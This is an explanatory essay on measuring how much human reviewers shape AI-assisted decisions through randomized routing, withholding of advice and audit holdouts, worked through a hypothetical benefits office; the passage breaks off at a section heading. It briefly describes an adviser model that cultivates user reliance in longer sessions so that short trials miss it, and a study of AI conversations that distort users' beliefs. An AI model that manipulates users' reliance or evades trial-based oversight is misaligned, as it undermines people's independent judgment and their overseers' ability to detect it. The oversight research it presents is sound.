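# Assigning reviewers, AI advice and audits at random to measure human influence on decisions

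## Why human influence on AI-assisted decisions is hard to see

In many organizations, an algorithm and a person now share the work of deciding cases. The algorithm gives AI advice, such as a risk score or a recommendation, and a reviewer, the person who makes or approves the decision, accepts the advice or departs from it. The reviewer's influence is the difference they make to the outcome. Ordinary records rarely contain enough information to measure it, but an organization can estimate it by randomly choosing which reviewer gets a case, whether the reviewer sees the advice, or which cases get a separate check.

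A hypothetical benefits office decides 1,000 claims a month. An AI system recommends paying or refusing each claim, and a caseworker signs the decision. In one month, caseworkers follow 940 of the recommendations and override the other 60, so the office reports that its staff approve 94% of the AI's recommendations.

Very different offices could report that number. The caseworkers may be experienced people who would have reached the same answers alone, and who agree with the AI because both read the evidence in the same way. They may be approving claims without reading them, and sending back only the forms that lack a signature. Or they may pass the routine claims quickly and spend their time on the few where the AI has made a serious mistake, such as refusing a disabled claimant because it misread a doctor's letter. With made-up figures, the offices compare like this:

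| How the caseworkers work | Agreement with the AI when they see its advice | Agreement if the office hid the advice | What the 60 departures are |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would have reached the same answers alone | 94% | 94% | Differences of opinion, some right and some wrong |
| They approve without reading | 94% | 75% | Forms with a missing signature |
| They correct the few cases that matter | 94% | 85% | Serious mistakes by the AI |

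A manager sees only the column in which all the offices look alike. Each caseworker decides a claim once, after seeing the advice, so nobody learns what the same person would have decided without it. The log lists the 60 departures from the advice, but finding out whether they were improvements takes a separate check. A high approval rate is not necessarily a bad sign, because if the AI is right about 94% of claims, perfect reviewers would approve its advice on 94%. Telling staff to disagree more often would not help, since they could meet any target by overruling the AI on haphazardly chosen claims.

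Permission requests in Claude Code, a programming assistant from Anthropic, are a real example. The program can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate might be about right, since most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users also reject 39% of the plans the program proposes, so they can be selective. But when a research firm replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command in a study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than real users would, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with an automated check. Even so, the study measured how often testers refused a dangerous command, which the approval rate could not show.

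Heavy workloads make approval without reading a realistic worry in government too. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) describes American agency adjudicators whose crushing caseloads and high production quotas give them good reason to ratify a prediction quickly. Engstrom and Ho point out that if every adjudicator follows the same algorithm, decisions become more consistent, and the agency can seem to have cured its old problem of arbitrary rulings. Where a law requires a person to take part in a decision, the approval rate doesn't show whether that person's role is more than a formality.

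Research on oversight can also leave out reviewers' decisions. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on what checks on AI in public services should establish, studies how a routing procedure determines which AI outputs reach human reviewers. It includes no observations of reviewers' decisions and lists testing them as future work.

### Why courts can be studied and most offices cannot

Much more is known about the influence of judges, because many courts assign them at random. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, the clerk's office draws a judge from an automated system when someone files a case, according to the court's *Case Assignment and Numbering* page. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee explains that courts do this to stop people from steering cases to a sympathetic judge and so to protect public trust. Random assignment also lets researchers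 measure judges' influence, because over many cases each judge gets about the same mix of defendants, and a large gap between judges' decisions must therefore come mostly from the judges. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, describe a New Jersey study from 1932 in which the most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of the convicted defendants assigned to that courtroom by chance, and the most lenient 33.6%. They count at least 136 studies that use such differences among judges, patent examiners, doctors and other officials. Researchers included patent offices because, within a field of technology, the assignment of applications to examiners seemed close to random. Assignment is not fully random in either patent offices or courts. Examiners specialize even within narrow fields, and in March 2024 the federal judiciary tightened its policy because litigants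 could effectively choose a judge by where they filed, as U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) reports.

Most organizations don't assign cases even roughly at random. They send them to whoever knows the subject or has time that week, or a manager hands them out. (The US patent office has moved this way too. The USPTO manual describes an automated system that looks for the "best available examiner" for each application.) Suppose a senior caseworker in a benefits office overrules the AI on 12% of claims and a new colleague on 2%. If the manager gives the senior caseworker the disputed medical claims and the newcomer the simple renewals, the difference in claims may explain the whole gap. Comparing whole branches has the same problem. Engstrom and Ho give the example of the US Social Security Administration, which tested grouping similar cases by comparing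 branches that had volunteered to do it with branches that had refused. Fewer errors in the volunteering branches could have come from the grouping or from having managers keen enough to volunteer.

### Three ways of using chance

An office can deliberately set up the kind of comparison that courts get as a side effect. In *random routing*, chance decides which reviewer gets a case, with probabilities that the office knows. The probabilities need not be equal, so a part-time caseworker can get half as many claims. An exam board uses random routing when it shuffles the scripts before dealing them out to markers. If one marker's large pile then averages ten points below the rest, the marker is the likely reason. The choice of marker can matter a great deal. The New Jersey study described an earlier experiment in which over a hundred mathematics teachers graded the same exam, and the scores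 ran from 28 to 92. Random routing shows how far the outcome depends on who reviews the case. It can't answer the question of the 94% by itself, because caseworkers who make nearly the same decisions may all be careful people with the same training, or may all be approving without reading.

*Randomized withholding* means hiding the AI advice from the reviewer in a randomly chosen share of cases. In the benefits office, the system would still record its recommendation for every claim, and the office would compare how often caseworkers matched it with and without seeing it. A 94% match on the claims where the advice was hidden would suggest that it was changing few decisions. A 75% match on those claims would mean that it was changing many, but wouldn't show whether the changes were improvements.

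In an *audit holdout*, the office keeps a random share of cases out of one step of the normal process and checks them to learn what that step adds. An airport does something similar when it opens a few bags at random, whatever the scanner shows. If those bags hold forbidden items about as often as the bags the scanner picks out, the scanner is adding little. The benefits office would leave out the caseworker. Some of the AI's recommendations would go straight to auditors, while other claims would go through a caseworker first and then to the same auditors. The difference in errors would be the caseworkers' contribution. It would be large in the office that corrects serious mistakes, but little more than missing signatures where nobody reads the claims.

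Ordinary quality control resembles this but provides less information. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US tax authority, the IRS, records calls to its help line and reviews a random sample. By the IRS's own count, 91.4% of answers about tax law were accurate in 2023. That figure is useful for the service as a whole, but it doesn't measure how much any one step of the process contributes to accuracy, because no comparison group skipped the step.

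### Why measure more than once

An office that runs such a test when it installs the AI has reason to keep repeating it, because human influence may decline slowly, through changes that each look sensible at the time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to society as a whole. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed human labor and thought, and as AI supplies more of both, organizations that insist on close human involvement lose ground to those that don't. This can happen without any AI rebelling or deceiving anyone. The paper extends the argument to a permanent loss of human control over civilization. That is a much larger claim than one about a benefits office, and the case for it rests more on reasoning about incentives than on data. Even if that conclusion is wrong,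 a slow decline is easy to miss without repeated measurements.

Kulveit and colleagues mostly propose national measures. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labor and capital, the amount of unsupervised AI spending, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. For culture, they suggest tracking the share of widely consumed content that comes mainly from people. Their political indicators include AI's role in legal processes and policymaking, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether humans can still follow it. They want similar measures for narrower systems such as research and education, but give no method that a single office could apply.

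That gap affects an item on Kulveit and colleagues' own list, the number of corporate decisions that AI primarily makes. To count them, somebody has to classify decisions that a person signed after seeing AI advice. The 940 approved claims could be classified as made primarily by AI or by people, depending on which kind of office produced them. Kulveit and colleagues seem aware of the difficulty, since their open research questions include how to tell AI that usefully extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. A national index built on approval logs would have the same ambiguity as the 94% figure, but across the whole economy.

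*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives a more formal reason for repeating the measurement. It models a person and an adviser that can only talk, and tracks the fraction of the person's behavior that follows the advice, which rises with use and falls with disuse. If each round of use removes a tenth of the independence that remains, and nothing restores it, someone who starts by following the advice 20% of the time will follow it about 72% of the time after ten rounds. Certifying a limit on influence once, on the day of deployment, therefore guarantees very little about influence later on. In one worked example, the adviser's best strategy is to answer plainly in sessions of fifteen rounds and to cultivate reliance in sessions of sixteen, so a short trial could miss the problem. Oberman calls the equation for reliance a deliberate caricature, and the strategic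 part of the result applies only to an adviser that gains from the person's approval, which a simple risk score does not. Habit alone could still raise a caseworker's reliance on a score, but how fast that happens in a real office has to be measured.

The largest attempt to observe loss of influence directly is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 1.5 million private consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The researchers found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not determine. They mostly measured *potential* because they could seldom tell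 a user's values or later actions from a transcript. The benefits office has a related problem with its log, but unlike the researchers, it controls who sees which advice and can look up what happened to the claim.

### Where the ideas come from

No published proposal appears to combine random routing, randomized withholding and audit holdouts to track human influence inside an organization. The combination draws on literatures that developed separately, mostly for other purposes. Economists who study judges, for instance, usually want to know how prison or pre-trial detention affects people, and they use differences among judges as an instrument to estimate those effects.

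Engstrom and Ho's proposal comes closest to the full design. In what they call prospective benchmarking, an agency that adopts an AI tool would keep a random set of cases for conventional human review and compare the results. For example, the agency could switch off Insight, a program that flags possible quality problems in Social Security disability decisions, for some cases, or have securities investigators work some cases without risk scores. Engstrom and Ho call these cases a "hold-out" set, but this is randomized withholding, because a person still decides each case, just without the tool. They mainly want to know whether the tool works, but they also expect the comparison to show whether the human in the loop provides real oversight, and they value the practice it gives staff in deciding cases unaided. They don't specify how to staff the reviews, and they don't propose routing cases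 at random. In later work, Ho and colleagues ask agencies to measure human performance before adopting AI and to keep monitoring afterwards, with field experiments or randomized trials for systems that decide cases automatically.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a statistical method for comparing a human with AI advice against both a human alone and an AI alone, which is the comparison the benefits office needs. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) extends the question to people who receive the advice repeatedly. Audit holdouts come from the random checks that agencies already make on their own work.

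Engstrom and Ho doubted that agencies would adopt benchmarking voluntarily, because an agency gains more from advertising an AI success than from discovering a failure. They suggested that Congress or the President could require it, or that courts could treat decisions made with an unbenchmarked system as arbitrary.

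## What each kind of randomization can estimate

Saying that an AI or a reviewer influenced a decision means comparing it with the decision that would have been made under other conditions. Statisticians describe this comparison using *potential outcomes*, the results a claim would have under each possible condition, only one of which is ever observed. The unobserved results can't be recovered for a single claim, but random assignment lets us estimate their average across a large group. If a coin toss decides which claims reach a caseworker with the AI's advice hidden, those claims will be similar on average to the rest. Their average result is therefore a good estimate of what would have happened to the other claims had their advice been hidden too.

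The effects the benefits office can estimate depend on what it randomizes. Suppose it has 20 reviewers and 2,000 claims. A computer assigns each claim to a random reviewer and, separately, selects 1,000 claims at random on which the reviewer will see the AI's advice. Reviewers match the AI on 80% of claims when the advice is hidden and on 94% when they see it. The standard deviation of their refusal rates, roughly a typical reviewer's distance from the average, is 8 percentage points without the advice and 3 with it.

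### Advice, decisions and outcomes

Ben-Michael and colleagues developed their notation for a bail trial in Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score in a random half of hearings. In the benefits office, the same letters mean the following:

- *A* is the AI's advice: 1 if it recommends refusing the claim, 0 if it recommends paying.
- *Z* records whether the reviewer sees the advice: 1 for shown, 0 for hidden.
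- *D* is the reviewer's decision: 1 for refusing, 0 for paying.
- *Y* is the outcome: 1 if the office pays someone who turns out to be ineligible, 0 if that doesn't happen.

Brackets mark the potential results. *D*(1) is the decision that the reviewer would make with the advice (human-with-AI), and *D*(0) is the decision without it (human-alone). *Y*(0) is what would happen if the office paid the claim. The AI-alone decision is *A*. The office needs to know *A* even for claims where it hides the advice, so the AI has to record a recommendation that the reviewer never sees, which is called silent deployment.

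The 80% figure measures how alike the reviewers and the AI are. The rise from 80% to 94% when reviewers see the advice means that showing it changed at least 14% of decisions. The true share could be higher, because some reviewers may react against the advice and abandon an answer they would have reached alone. That can have happened on at most 6% of claims, the share on which reviewers departed from visible advice. If it happened on all of them, the advice moved reviewers toward it on 20% of claims and away from it on 6%, changing 26% of decisions in total. The office can therefore conclude that its AI changes between 14% and 26% of decisions, but it can't identify which ones.

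Those figures apply to an office where reviewers see the advice half the time. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that a judge's readiness to follow an algorithm depends partly on how the experimenters set up the study, and says that most researchers treat it as a fixed trait. Reviewers who get advice on every claim might rely on it more, or tire of it.

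### The outcomes that nobody observes

None of this shows whether the advice made decisions better. To find out, the office has to compare decisions with outcomes, which it doesn't know for many claims. A later check can reveal that the office paid an ineligible claimant, but if it refuses a claim and nobody appeals or investigates, it never learns whether the refusal was a mistake. This is the *selective labels* problem, named after the paper *The Selective Labels Problem*, which illustrates it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if the judge releases that defendant.

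In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem while advising a company that wanted to use machine learning in small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that the officers had made, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid. When the model would have made a loan that the officers had refused, there was no repayment record to check. The company could therefore test whether the model would prevent bad loans, but not whether it could safely widen access to credit.

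More data of the same kind won't help, because the refused cases are probably different from the approved ones. An analyst might fill the gap by assuming that a refused applicant would have behaved like an approved applicant with the same income and credit history. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact estimates under an assumption like this, but notes that the problem is worse when the person deciding sees information the algorithm lacks. Organizations often keep a human reviewer because they hope the reviewer will notice such information.

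### What the office can work out exactly

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a method that avoids part of the problem. The table below gives made-up results for the benefits office, consistent with its 80% and 94% agreement. The made-up results don't account for sampling error, which would be considerable with so few claims.

| AI recommends | Reviewer decides | What a later check finds | Claims with advice hidden | Claims with advice shown |
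|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | Eligible | 578 | 631 |
| Pay | Pay | Ineligible | 47 | 39 |
| Pay | Refuse | No check | 75 | 30 |
| Refuse | Pay | Eligible | 112 | 24 |
| Refuse | Pay | Ineligible | 13 | 6 |
| Refuse | Refuse | No check | 175 | 270 |

The office can count wrongful payments directly. Reviewers paid 60 ineligible people when the advice was hidden and 45 when they saw it, so the advice prevented about 15 wrongful payments. The office can't count wrongful refusals, because nobody checked the refused claims, but it can estimate how much the advice changed their number. The coin toss gave both groups about the same number of eligible claimants. Reviewers paid 690 of them without the advice and 655 with it, so the advice caused about 35 more wrongful refusals. Overall, the advice added about 20 errors per 1,000 claims.

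In general, the office may think one kind of error worse than the other. Let a wrongful payment cost 1 and a wrongful refusal cost ℓ. The change in cost from showing the advice is then:

[Pr(*Y*=1, *D*=0 | shown) − Pr(*Y*=1, *D*=0 | hidden)] − ℓ × [Pr(*Y*=0, *D*=0 | shown) − Pr(*Y*=0, *D*=0 | hidden)]

The first bracket is the change in wrongful payments. The second is the change in correct payments, which is subtracted because each correct payment lost is an additional wrongful refusal. Here the result is −0.015 + 0.035ℓ, so the advice is worth having only if a wrongful payment is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. D'Amour points out that in lending the two errors affect different people, since a default harms the lender and an unfair refusal harms the applicant. The same is true of benefits. An office that counted only the overpayments it could see would judge this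 AI a success because it would miss the added wrongful refusals.

The calculation needs some assumptions, most of which the office can satisfy through the study's design. The office must choose at random who sees the advice, and every type of claim must have some chance of being in either group. The advice must affect the claimant only through the decision. This condition fails if a reviewer tells a claimant that the computer recommended refusal and the claimant withdraws. Advice on one claim must also not change the reviewer's later decisions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* notes that Ben-Michael and colleagues' method doesn't address such carry-over.

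Ben-Michael and colleagues also define "error" narrowly, judging each decision only by *Y*(0), what would happen after the lenient choice. This is reasonable for benefits, where the question is whether the claimant qualifies. It works less well in medicine, because a drug would not necessarily help a patient who would get worse without it. Judging that decision properly requires knowing what would happen under both choices, which they say generally takes stronger assumptions.

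### Why AI-alone gets a range

The reviewers made every decision in this experiment, so the office never saw the AI decide a claim alone. It can still work out a lot about what would have happened without reviewers, because removing them would have changed decisions only where they disagreed with the AI.

When reviewers saw the AI's advice, they paid 30 claims that it had recommended refusing. Later checks found 24 of these claimants eligible and 6 ineligible, so the AI alone would have made 24 errors that reviewers avoided and avoided 6 that they made, a net increase of 18. Reviewers also refused 30 claims that the AI had recommended paying, and nobody knows whether those claimants were eligible. On these claims, the AI alone would have made 30 more errors than reviewers if none of the claimants was eligible, and 30 fewer if all were. Overall, the AI alone would have made anywhere from 12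 fewer errors to 48 more than reviewers who saw its advice.

That range includes zero, so it doesn't show which is better. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow it by also using the claims where the advice was hidden. Among the claims that the AI recommended paying, reviewers without the advice paid 47 ineligible people, and reviewers with it paid 39. Both groups should contain about the same number of ineligible people, so at least 8 of the 30 unexplained refusals must have been correct. This narrows the range to between 4 and 48 more errors, so the office can conclude that the AI alone would do worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that no method can narrow the range further without extra assumptions.

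D'Amour gives a formula for the width of the range when an office has only one group: (1 + ℓ) × Pr(*D*=1, *A*=0). The probability is the share of claims that the reviewer refused and the AI would have paid, here 30 in 1,000. If both errors count equally (ℓ = 1), the width is 60 errors per 1,000 claims, which matches the distance from −12 to 48. The more often reviewers refuse claims the AI would pay, the wider the range and the less an office can learn this way about the AI alone.

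The office would not need a range if it let the AI decide some claims by itself. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomized experiment of this kind, which compared an algorithm with human underwriters on car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, and the gap came mostly from risky and complicated ones, where many people would have expected human judgment to help most. An experiment like this may be impossible where the law requires a person to decide or where a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty, and a range is then the best available answer.

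### Without the AI, or without the reviewer

Hiding the advice shows what would happen without the AI, though people often take it to show what would happen without the human. In the 20-reviewer office, taking away the AI would change between 14% and 26% of decisions, while taking away the reviewers would change 6%, because that is how often they depart from the advice they see.

The office could have read the 6% straight from its log, with no experiment at all. D'Amour explains the asymmetry. An analyst can run an AI on an old case and see what it would have recommended, but can't ask a loan officer who has already decided with the AI's help to decide the same case afresh without it. So the office needs randomized withholding to learn how many decisions the AI changes, while a record of the AI's advice is enough to count the decisions that reviewers change. (The system should save the recommendation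 before the reviewer touches the claim. If a caseworker corrects a mistyped income and the AI then updates its advice, a log of the final recommendation will miss the correction.)

The two shares don't add up to 100%, and both can be small. If the reviewers and the AI, each working alone, would reach the same answer on 99% of claims, removing either would change almost nothing. A small effect from removing the reviewers therefore doesn't show that the AI is in control.

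The same goes for accuracy. In the benefits office, reviewers who see the AI's advice make fewer errors than the AI would make alone, so having them check it improves accuracy. But the same reviewers make 20 fewer errors per 1,000 when they don't see the advice, so the office would improve accuracy further by withholding it.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found nearly the reverse in an online fact-checking experiment. About 1,500 people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The researchers already knew the answers, so they had no selective labels problem and could compare all three ways of deciding. People who saw the AI's estimate were right 73.5% of the time. The researchers predicted that people without it would be right 67.3% of the time, and a follow-up experiment came out close to their predictions. By that comparison,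 the AI added about six percentage points. But the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, so on average people added only about 0.2 points to its accuracy.

The results behind that average varied with the AI's confidence. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had followed it. When it was completely unsure, and following it would have been no better than a coin toss, they were right 62% of the time. Sending only the uncertain statements to people, along with the AI's estimate, would have raised accuracy to a predicted 75.1%. That benefit depends on the model. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from 2026, the best combination of people and AI was negligibly better than the AI alone.

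### What an audit holdout adds to the log

The benefits office can already judge half of its 60 overrides. In 30 of them, the reviewer paid against the AI's advice, and later checks show that the reviewer was right 24 times. In the other 30, the reviewer refused a claim that the AI would have paid. To judge these, the office needs an audit holdout, in which the AI's recommendation takes effect on a random share of claims. If the holdout showed that 20 of the 30 refusals were correct, the estimate of errors prevented by human review would narrow from a range of 4 to 48 per 1,000 claims to 28.

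In a benefits office, auditors might get the same answer by investigating the refused claims, because they can look up whether a claimant was eligible. But to find out whether a jailed defendant would flee or a rejected borrower would repay, somebody has to release the defendant or make the loan.

Zalando, an online fashion retailer, tested its staff's price overrides by blocking some of them at random. An algorithm sets the company's prices, and category managers can replace them with their own discounts. According to *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024), company records showed that these overrides covered about 7% of daily prices, but not whether they made money. In two field experiments, managers proposed prices as usual, and the researchers then blocked the proposals for randomly chosen groups of similar products, leaving the algorithm's prices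 in place. They randomized groups rather than single products because a shopper who finds one dress too expensive may buy another like it, which would bias the comparison.

The first experiment covered only the overrides that Zalando's forecasts rated worst. Blocking them raised profit on those products by 237%. The second covered the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking the overrides cut revenue on the affected products by 38% but had no statistically significant effect on profit. The overrides did affect profit, but good and bad ones canceled each other out. When the researchers split them by forecast quality, blocking the better half lowered profits. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* found a similar mixture at a retailer of car parts. Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it for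 products whose sales were still growing.

An organization can also randomize the power to override, instead of blocking individual overrides. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a credit-scoring company to give a random half of its lenders a slider for adjusting the machine's score. That design measures what people do when they know they have discretion. At Zalando, managers in the first experiment didn't know that the company was blocking some of their prices, so they had no reason to change how they worked.

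### Whether it matters which reviewer decides

Random routing answers another question: would this claimant have got a different decision from the person at the next desk? In the 20-reviewer office, reviewers without the advice refuse 25% of claims on average. With a standard deviation of 8 points, and rates that cluster around the average in the usual bell shape, about two-thirds of reviewers refuse between 17% and 33%. Two reviewers picked at random differ by about nine points on average. (Some of the spread in any real set of figures is luck, and the office has to subtract it first. The 8 and the 3 are what remains.)

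With the advice, the average refusal rate is 30%, the standard deviation is 3 points, and two randomly chosen reviewers differ by about 3.5 points. The advice has made a claimant's result depend much less on which reviewer handles the claim. Decisions are more consistent, but the office can't tell from this whether they are more accurate. Nor is the consistency independent evidence of how closely reviewers follow the AI, because high agreement with the AI limits how much their refusal rates can differ. If every reviewer agrees with the AI on 94% of claims, and the AI recommends refusing 30%, then every reviewer must refuse between 24% and 36%.

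Refusal rates also miss some disagreements. Two reviewers who each refuse 25% of claims could be refusing entirely different claims, and would then disagree on half of all claims despite having the same refusal rate. The office can't detect this if each claim goes to only one reviewer. It would have to give some claims to two reviewers independently.

Economists who use differences among judges to estimate the effects of prison or detention must also assume that the judge affects the defendant only through the decision, as *Leniency Designs* (2025) sets out. A caseworker who refuses a claim but explains how to reapply would violate this assumption. Random assignment alone is enough for the office to measure how much reviewers differ.

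### Why variation is not influence

Two other offices, with the same 94% agreement, show why the spread between reviewers doesn't measure how much human judgment remains.

In one of them, the AI misreads letters from a particular hospital and wrongly recommends refusing 6% of claims. All 20 reviewers have learned to spot the problem and pay every one of those claims, so they prevent 60 errors per 1,000 claims, with no variation between them. Random routing correctly shows that it makes no difference which reviewer gets a claim, but it doesn't measure the large difference between having a reviewer and having none.

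In the other office, the AI is always right, and careless reviewers refuse good claims that the AI recommended paying. The most careful reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of claims, the least careful 11%, and the rest are spread evenly in between. On average they override the AI on 6% of claims, and their refusal rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the same as in the original 20-reviewer office. Here the variation does come from human influence, but all of that influence is harmful, adding 60 errors per 1,000 claims.

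To tell good overrides from bad ones, the office needs outcomes as well as decisions. Random routing can help because it eases the selective labels problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that a case left without an outcome by one decision-maker might have had one under another. The office can't see how the claims refused by a strict reviewer would have turned out, but it can see the outcomes of the many similar claims that a lenient reviewer paid.

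Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this idea to study bail judges in a large American city. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and often overrode it, and defendants were assigned to judges almost at random. A judge might override the algorithm only because they prefer to release more people, or fewer, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers asked how many of the 80% that the algorithm rated safest would have missed court or been arrested again.

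Some of those defendants were in jail, so nobody knew whether they would have committed misconduct if released. To estimate this, the researchers compared judges. Among defendants with low risk scores, they tracked how misconduct changed from stricter judges to more lenient ones, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who released everyone. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. Both groups overrode it about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not have shown which judges were better.

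These results depend on the extended trend being right. Without the trend or the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The researchers also assumed that the judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law required, though the findings remained when they varied the method and the definition of misconduct. The result may not apply to other courts. In the Wisconsin trial, following the risk score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did.

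### The designs side by side

| Design | Estimand | Main assumptions | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the AI's advice, with no randomization | Share of decisions that reviewers change after seeing the advice (6% in the example) | The system saves the advice before the reviewer acts | Whether the changes are improvements, and what reviewers would do without the AI |
| Randomized withholding | Change in decisions and errors from showing the advice (14 points more agreement, 20 more errors per 1,000) | Chance decides who sees the advice; the advice affects people only through the decision; no carry-over between cases | AI-alone performance, which gets only a range |
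| Audit holdout of human review | Change in errors or other outcomes from having a reviewer (28 fewer errors per 1,000, if 20 of the 30 refusals prove correct) | Chance decides which cases skip review; the AI's decision takes effect, or auditors can establish the right answer | What reviewers would do without the AI; good and bad overrides can cancel out in the average |
| Random routing | Spread of decision rates among reviewers (a standard deviation of 3 points with the advice) | Chance decides who gets each case; the office subtracts the spread due to luck | Corrections that all reviewers make, and disagreements between reviewers with equal rates |
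| Random routing with randomized withholding | Change in that spread from showing the advice (from 8 points to 3) | The assumptions of both designs | Whether more consistent decisions are also more accurate |

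## How many cases must be left to chance

The benefits office's made-up results left out sampling error. With 1,000 real claims in each group, one group would get more of the difficult ones by chance, and a gap of ten errors could easily appear even if the advice had no effect. The number of claims the office needs depends mostly on how small an effect it wants to detect.

Suppose reviewers get 5% of claims wrong when they see the advice, and the office wants to know whether they would get 6% wrong without it. (Assume that auditors can establish the right answer to every claim.) The office first has to accept two risks. The *significance level* is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, usually set at 5%. *Power* is the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, usually set at 80%. The researchers behind a hospital study, *The impact of a multifaceted intervention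 to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*, used a standard formula that also works for groups of different sizes:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/k + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here *n* is the number of claims with the advice hidden, and *k* is the number of claims with the advice shown for each hidden one. The error rates are *p*₁ with the advice and *p*₂ without it. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives the two *z* values as 1.96 and 0.84 for 5% significance and 80% power, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. With equal groups, *k* is 1, so *n* is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.01², or about 8,150. The office therefore needs about 8,150 claims in each group, or 16,300 in all.

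Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of claims needed. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% would take about 31,000 claims in each group. Most published trials are much smaller. The review of 274 trials in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* found medians of 89 decision-makers and 28 decisions each. A trial of that size, with about 2,500 decisions, could reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 7.7%, but would usually miss a rise to 6%.

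### The price of hiding the advice

If the advice helps, hiding it makes mistakes more likely, so the office may want to hide it in only 10% of cases. Then *k* is 9, and the formula gives about 4,840 claims without advice. To collect them, the office has to decide about 48,400 claims in all, nearly three times as many as with an even split. *How to calculate sample size in animal and human studies* reports that a two-to-one split requires 12% more subjects than an even split, and a three-to-one split requires 33% more.

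| Share of claims with advice hidden | Hidden claims | Claims in all | Time at 1,000 claims a month | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8,150 | 16,300 | 16 months | 82 |
| A quarter | 5,670 | 22,700 | 23 months | 57 |
| A tenth | 4,840 | 48,400 | 4 years | 48 |

The last column is for the effect the office is trying to detect, one extra mistake for every 100 hidden claims. Going from a half to a quarter avoids 25 mistakes and delays the answer by about seven months. Going to a tenth avoids only nine more and adds another two years, by which time the office may have replaced the AI. For an effect this small, a quarter looks like the better choice.

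Keeping a bad tool also does harm. In the earlier example, the AI's advice added 20 errors per 1,000 claims. An office that handled 1,000 claims a month and kept that AI without testing it would make 48 extra errors in under two and a half months, and would go on making them. In a test, claimants whose reviewers did not see the advice would be better off. A useless tool does less damage, but the office still pays for it and reviewers still spend time reading its advice.

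Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, turn this comparison into a formula. They study marketers who try two versions of an advertisement on some customers and then send the better one to everybody else. A longer test makes the choice more reliable but gives more people the worse version, and leaves fewer to benefit from the result. The best number in each group is:

n = √[(N/4) × r + (3r/4)²] − 3r/4, where r = (s/σ)²

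*N* is the number of cases the choice will affect, *s* is the standard deviation of a single result, and *σ* is how far apart the options might plausibly be. For the benefits office, let *N* be 60,000 claims, five years' work. Each decision is either right or wrong, so *s* is about 0.23 at these error rates. If the office thinks the two ways of working probably differ by about a point, *σ* is roughly 0.01. The test then needs about 2,430 claims in each group, less than a third of the 8,150 in the standard calculation, and takes five months. If the caseload were four times as large, the number of claims needed in each group would only about double.

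The smaller test works because the office keeps whichever option did better, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. It would choose the worse option about one time in seven, mostly when the two were so close that the mistake did little harm. Feit and Berman also show that a small holdout can make sense when there is already good reason to expect one option to do better, as an office may have if its AI did well in earlier trials.

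Their method suits a decision about whether to keep the AI. It is less useful to an office that wants to track how much its reviewers or its AI contribute, because 2,430 claims in each group would leave a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the office estimated a benefit of one point, the true benefit could easily be zero. The formula also treats all losses as one sum of money, so the office would first have to put a price on wrongful refusals.

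### Why the number of reviewers matters

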